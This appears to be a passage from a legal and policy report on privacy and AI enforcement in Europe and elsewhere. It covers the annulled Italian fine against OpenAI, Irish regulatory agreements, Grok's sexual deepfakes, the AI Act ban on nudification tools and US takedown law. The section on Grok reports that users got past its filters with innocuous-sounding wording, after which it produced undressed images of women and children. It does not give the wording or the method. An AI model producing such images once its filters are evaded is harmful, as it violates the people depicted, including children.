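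OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled it on jurisdiction alone, without considering the other nine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The ruling depended on when OpenAI gained a recognised establishment in the EU. It had none when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, with the Italian case already under way, the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment.

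The Garante had sent Ireland its files on violations that were still going on, and kept those on violations it regarded as complete before that date. The judge rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. The opinion says that if a company sets up its main establishment in the EU while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority there. The Garante pointed out that the opinion was "mainly" about continuing violations, but the judge read that word as not excluding completed ones. The Garante could therefore keep the case only if it had reached a final decision by 15 February 2024, and it took nearly nine months longer.

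ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds two points in the judgment's favour. If jurisdiction depended on the type of violation, a court would have to examine the substance of a case before it knew who was allowed to decide it. Other national authorities with open cases against OpenAI had also sent their files to Ireland.

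The firm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, are less sure. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), they argue that the judgment removes Italy's power without confirming that Ireland can judge what OpenAI did before it had an Irish establishment. That might leave no authority able to rule on the launch period. The judge wrote that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland, which supports the firm's reading, but an Italian court cannot compel the Irish regulator to pursue it.

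The Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), a timeline of the case, listed no appeal as of late November 2026, but may be incomplete.

Italy has had more freedom with companies that have no base in the EU. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. The findings were similar to those against OpenAI. Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, its privacy notice was inadequate and it did not check ages. But no lead authority elsewhere could take over the case, as can happen when a company opens an office in Ireland before an investigation ends. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante has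 also fined the maker of Character.AI, another companion chatbot, €158,000.

### Agreements before training starts

European regulators have achieved more by negotiating with companies than by fining them. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks of the Italian ban in 2023, long before any fine. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and filters on the model's output. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

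In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its exchanges with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these exchanges ended in recommendations. The review describes them as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The process is meant to influence a product before it reaches the European market. According to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026), the regulator expects more cases about AI agents.

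Such a case arose within weeks. X's agent, Grok Bot, gathered information about people who had never agreed to use it, which X used to train models. The Irish regulator called this a serious concern and asked X to stop. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) cites a November POLITICO report that X had confirmed the suspension. The regulator's inquiries into images made with Grok are separate.

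On 4 December 2026 the regulator announced a wider result. Several companies that had planned to train on private messages obtained through AI agents have committed not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). This matters for people like Mira because, if one of her patients connects an agent to an email account, the agent can read everything she has written to that patient, and she would probably never know. The regulator says that training on private communications breaches the GDPR and that it will act if companies break their promises. Talks about health data and other sensitive information continue, though several companies have made commitments about those too.

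On 17 November 2026 Belgium's supervisory authority published a formal order against an unnamed app on which people build their own chatbots. Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* explains that the company could train on ordinary conversations without asking for consent, partly because users could reasonably expect it. It needed explicit consent to train on sensitive information, such as health, sexual orientation or religion, and did not have it. The company has 30 days to appeal and four months to comply. If it has not complied by then, it must pay €1,000 a day for each of two violations. The announcement does not mention any duty to retrain or delete models already trained on the sensitive conversations.

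### Has anyone been taken out of the weights?

No European authority is publicly known to have ordered a company to remove a named person's data from a model's weights. The Italian decision punished OpenAI for how it collected data and explained its use, and would not have changed the model even if it had been upheld. The Irish agreements and the Belgian order concern what companies may train on. Holmen's complaint comes closest, since noyb asked for the model to be trained further because of his case, but the complaint is still undecided.

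Companies say they cannot technically remove data in the way the law assumes. OpenAI told Schrems that it could not correct a single date, and told the Dutch complainant that it could not look people up in its training data. The European task force had already rejected technical impossibility as an excuse, The Decoder reports, and told OpenAI to make it easy for people to use their rights.

A regulator that wanted to order the removal of personal data from a model would also first have to establish, under the Board's Opinion 28/2024, that the model contains such data. Afterwards it would have to check that the data was gone, which existing tests of unlearning cannot prove.

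The Irish regulator says early engagement is the most effective way to get companies to respect data protection, and that individual complaints suit settlement when there is an obvious solution. The record supports this approach for data that a company has not yet used, because a promise not to train on private messages protects people more reliably than any known way of removing the messages afterwards. Such a promise does not help someone whose details a model has already learned. Cross-Border Data Forum leaves open whether the lack of formal decisions comes from procedure, from the difficulty of applying older rules to AI, or from political reluctance to burden the industry.

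noyb's own record is discouraging. Its list of AI cases includes 11 complaints against Meta, six of which it has marked as lost and five as pending, and eight against X, all pending.

Mira can sue a company without waiting for a regulator. Article 79 lets her do so in the courts of the country where she lives, and Article 82 lets her claim compensation for harm. The one-stop-shop rule applies to supervisory authorities, not courts, so the case would not have to go to Ireland. Under Article 78, she can also take the authority handling her complaint to court if it gives her no news for three months. She would have to find a lawyer and prove what the chatbot had said about her. A copy of the conversation, like the one Holmen kept, would help.

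## Who is liable for generated images of a real person

When a chatbot makes a false claim about Mira, she can usually complain to one company, because that company both trained the model and runs the service. A fake picture of her may involve six parties. Someone collects her photographs, someone fine-tunes a model on them, a website hosts the resulting file, a developer made the original image model, a service generates the picture, and a platform publishes it. The GDPR applies to only some of them. Lawmakers have recently tried to fill the gaps by banning certain tools and requiring platforms to remove certain pictures.

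### Where the GDPR stops

Saving Mira's 20 public photographs to a folder counts as processing her personal data. But Article 2 of the GDPR exempts individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity", so that people can keep address books and family albums without a legal basis. The exemption does not depend on good motives. Someone who trains a LoRA on her photographs at home and shows nobody the results may therefore fall outside the GDPR, unless a court decides that making sexual pictures of another person is not purely personal.

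The exemption ends when the person publishes the data. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that it did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a personal web page, because anyone on the internet could read the page. The exemption doesn't cover commercial activity either. So a person who uploads the file of Mira's face to a public site, or makes it for a reward on Civitai, becomes a controller and needs a legal basis. For a sexual model, her consent seems to be the only plausible one. It is less clear whether the exemption covers sharing the file in a small private group.

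Sites that host generative models of real people may have more responsibility since December 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Russmedia, which ran a Romanian classified-ads site. Someone had posted an advertisement there that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements, and that it should have looked for sensitive data before publication and checked that the advertiser was the woman herself or had her explicit consent. Russmedia also could not rely on the EU rules that normally protect hosts from liability for what users upload. The same reasoning might apply to sites that host models of real people or platforms that publish the generated images. But the court gave weight to Russmedia's right to use the advertisements for its own commercial purposes,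 and a model file with a bland name is much harder to recognize than an advertisement with a photograph.

The developer of the original model is the hardest to hold responsible under the GDPR because it may never have processed any data about Mira.

A company that generates pictures on its own computers processes the photograph a user uploads. The GDPR's household exemption does not cover the company, because recital 18 excludes those who supply the means for other people's personal activities. The company may still argue that the user decides what happens to the photograph and is therefore responsible, as two of Elon Musk's companies did in 2026.

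### What Grok did with one photograph

xAI makes Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest official account of the case. In July 2025 xAI released an image model that was better at keeping a person's face the same while changing the rest of the picture. On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures, including other people's. Users could also tag the @Grok account under someone's photograph and describe a change, and the account would post the result in the same public thread.

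Within days, users had found harmless-sounding wording that got past the filters, and Grok was generating undressed images of women and children on request. Neither company had a process for asking the person in the photograph for consent.

The estimates of scale differ because researchers and journalists sampled and counted in different ways.

| Source | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| News reports | 29 December to 8 January | 1.8 million sexualized images, at a rate that passed 6,000 an hour |
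| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualized images, more than 23,000 of them of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Over half of 20,000 sampled images showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Close to 10% of sampled images showed people in minimal clothing |

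The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, checked a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted. Its estimate of three million sexualized images in 11 days is more than 11,000 an hour, nearly twice the rate in the news reports. The estimate depends heavily on what is considered sexualized, since a count of minimal clothing includes swimwear. A picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it is real or agreed to it. The Canadian commissioner did not endorse any of the figures and concluded only that the images existed, which the companies did not deny.

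X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January xAI blocked the @Grok account from answering such requests, and the companies limited its image tools to paying subscribers. On 14 January they extended the block to the other versions of Grok. X later said that violations had fallen by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not given the original number of violations, and that taking more than ten days to respond was too slow for abuse on this scale. xAI had no reliable way to count the images made in its separate app.

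Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website. It adds that SpaceX, which now owns both companies, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million while preparing to go public.

### The user did it

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that users bore primary responsibility for the pictures because they chose the photographs and wrote the requests. The companies also argued that they did not need anyone's consent, since users acted for personal and artistic purposes.

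The commissioner rejected this in June 2026. Users supply the photograph and the instruction, but the companies built the tool, host it and offer it as a business, and they say in their privacy policies that they collect what users upload. A fake picture of an identifiable person is that person's information even though what it shows is false. Sexual pictures are sensitive, so the companies needed the express consent of the people shown. They also broke a rule that limits companies to purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a social network, but held that a company cannot use a difficulty it created as an excuse. The companies should have built strong safeguards before release.

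The companies' own risk assessments counted against them. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk, and X did not update its assessment to cover the new image model until March 2026, after the scandal.

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, asked the companies to suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and regular monitoring. "I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). Canadian law doesn't let his office fine companies or issue binding orders. The lawyer Samra takes the finding to mean that developers may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse of their systems, so it may carry weight elsewhere.

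European regulators have the powers that Dufresne lacks. On 17 February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced an inquiry into X's Irish company under four articles of the GDPR:

- Article 5 sets out the basic principles, such as fairness and accuracy.
- Article 6 requires a legal basis.
- Article 25 requires a company to build data protection into a product from the design stage.
- Article 35 requires an assessment of the risks before high-risk processing begins.

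Articles 25 and 35 are the most useful for people who have not yet been victims, because they cover how X designed and released the tool, regardless of what any user did with it. The Canadian finding about late and incomplete risk assessments points to a similar weakness, though under a different law.

The ICO, the British data-protection regulator, had opened formal investigations of X's Irish company and xAI two weeks earlier (ICO, 2026). The investigations cover the legal basis for using people's data and the safeguards in Grok's design. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Neither the Irish nor the British regulator appears to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

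The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote on 3 December that X had never mentioned Grok as a possible risk in its three annual risk reports. The Commission had not decided the case by then.

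*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that three teenagers in Tennessee sued over images that abusers had made from school photographs. On 23 November the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia filed their own lawsuits, claiming that the companies deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety. These claims rest on consumer protection and product design, so the states do not need to show that anyone mishandled a particular person's data.

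### Banning the tool

After the Grok scandal, EU lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" tools to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal. The member states and Parliament both introduced it in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) has prohibited selling, launching or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

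The ban on supplying a system applies in two situations. One is that making such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudify app. The other covers general tools, and all of the following must be true:

- The system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

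Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. A company does not break the law simply because somebody once gets past its filters. In December 2025, Grok users were getting such pictures thousands of times an hour with ordinary requests. If that had happened a year later, Grok would probably have met all three conditions.

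For users, the ban applies only if they use a system to make such material. Much like the GDPR, the AI Act also has a personal exemption. Article 2(10), in the consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts people who use AI systems in a purely personal, non-professional way from the Act's obligations for users. Someone who digitally undresses Mira in a photograph for private use may therefore not break the AI Act, even though the company that sold the app does.

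The developer of an open image model is a harder case. If fine-tuning the model on someone's face, which is quick and cheap, counts as a significant technical modification, the developer is not responsible for what the modified model does. If it does not, the developer would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which nobody knows how to build reliably. The regulation takes open release into account in determining which corrective measures are reasonable, but it does not settle this question. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German nonprofit, argued while lawmakers were negotiating that open-source developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for other people's misuse. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

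A LoRA file does nothing until someone adds it to a model, so a site that only stores the file may not be supplying an "AI system."

Enforcement has barely begun. National authorities share it with the European Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for systems built into very large platforms such as X. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Individuals can complain to an authority or go directly to court, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the first day the ban applied, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

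*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox confirming that the user had the person's consent. Indicator, the publication that ran the investigation, tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman. None refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

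The test also shows why the ban is hard to enforce. The woman in the picture did not exist, so undressing her was not illegal under the new rule, and a site could claim it would have blocked a picture of a real person. Testers cannot check this claim without a real person's photograph. Mantzarlis suggests legal protection for tests that use pictures donated for the purpose.

Britain has gone further and made it a crime to make or supply purported intimate image generators. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offences.

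### Removing the picture

The United States has focused on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real photographs. Since May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must identify the image, state that it was published without consent, and sign the request. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that do not comply.

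Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the new ban all lack a fixed deadline for platforms to remove a picture, whereas Britain now also requires removal within 48 hours. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. About one in six of the women were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, for example through a page that showed a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudify app. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual pictures of themselves live on a site, so the one-in-six figure mostly measures association with these sites rather than finished fakes.

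The table compares the three laws.

| | GDPR | AI Act ban | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The person shown, supervisory authorities and courts | National authorities, the AI Office, and people who complain or sue | The person shown, the Federal Trade Commission and prosecutors |
| How fast | A company has a month to answer a request, but an inquiry has no deadline | No deadline for a particular picture | 48 hours after a valid request |
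| Effect on the model | Possible, if it contains the person's data or a regulator restricts its use | The supplier must add safeguards or withdraw the system | None |
| Non-sexual pictures | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Files used privately at home | Usually exempt | The user is exempt, but the supplier of the tool may not be | Not covered until someone publishes a picture |
| Sites abroad | Covered if they offer services to people in the EU, but hard to punish | Covered if they supply the EU, but hard to punish | Hard to punish |

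A removal request covers one picture on one platform. If a stranger has a LoRA file of Mira, they can make another picture as soon as the first is removed, and she has to find each one herself. The ban on tools could prevent new pictures but cannot remove those already online.

All three laws are hard to enforce against sites abroad because a fine has little effect on a company with no office or known owner within reach. Authorities may have more success with the businesses that such sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that nudify sites still used Google and Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Shultz and colleagues propose legal duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. Civitai's ban shows that pressure from payment companies can work.

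Non-sexual pictures can also do serious harm. A realistic picture of Mira treating a patient while drunk could end her career, but neither the AI Act ban nor the Take It Down Act covers it. She could use the GDPR against whoever published it, since it is false information about her, and perhaps against the service that generated it. The AI Act ban leaves in place national laws that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity, so her other options would depend on the country.
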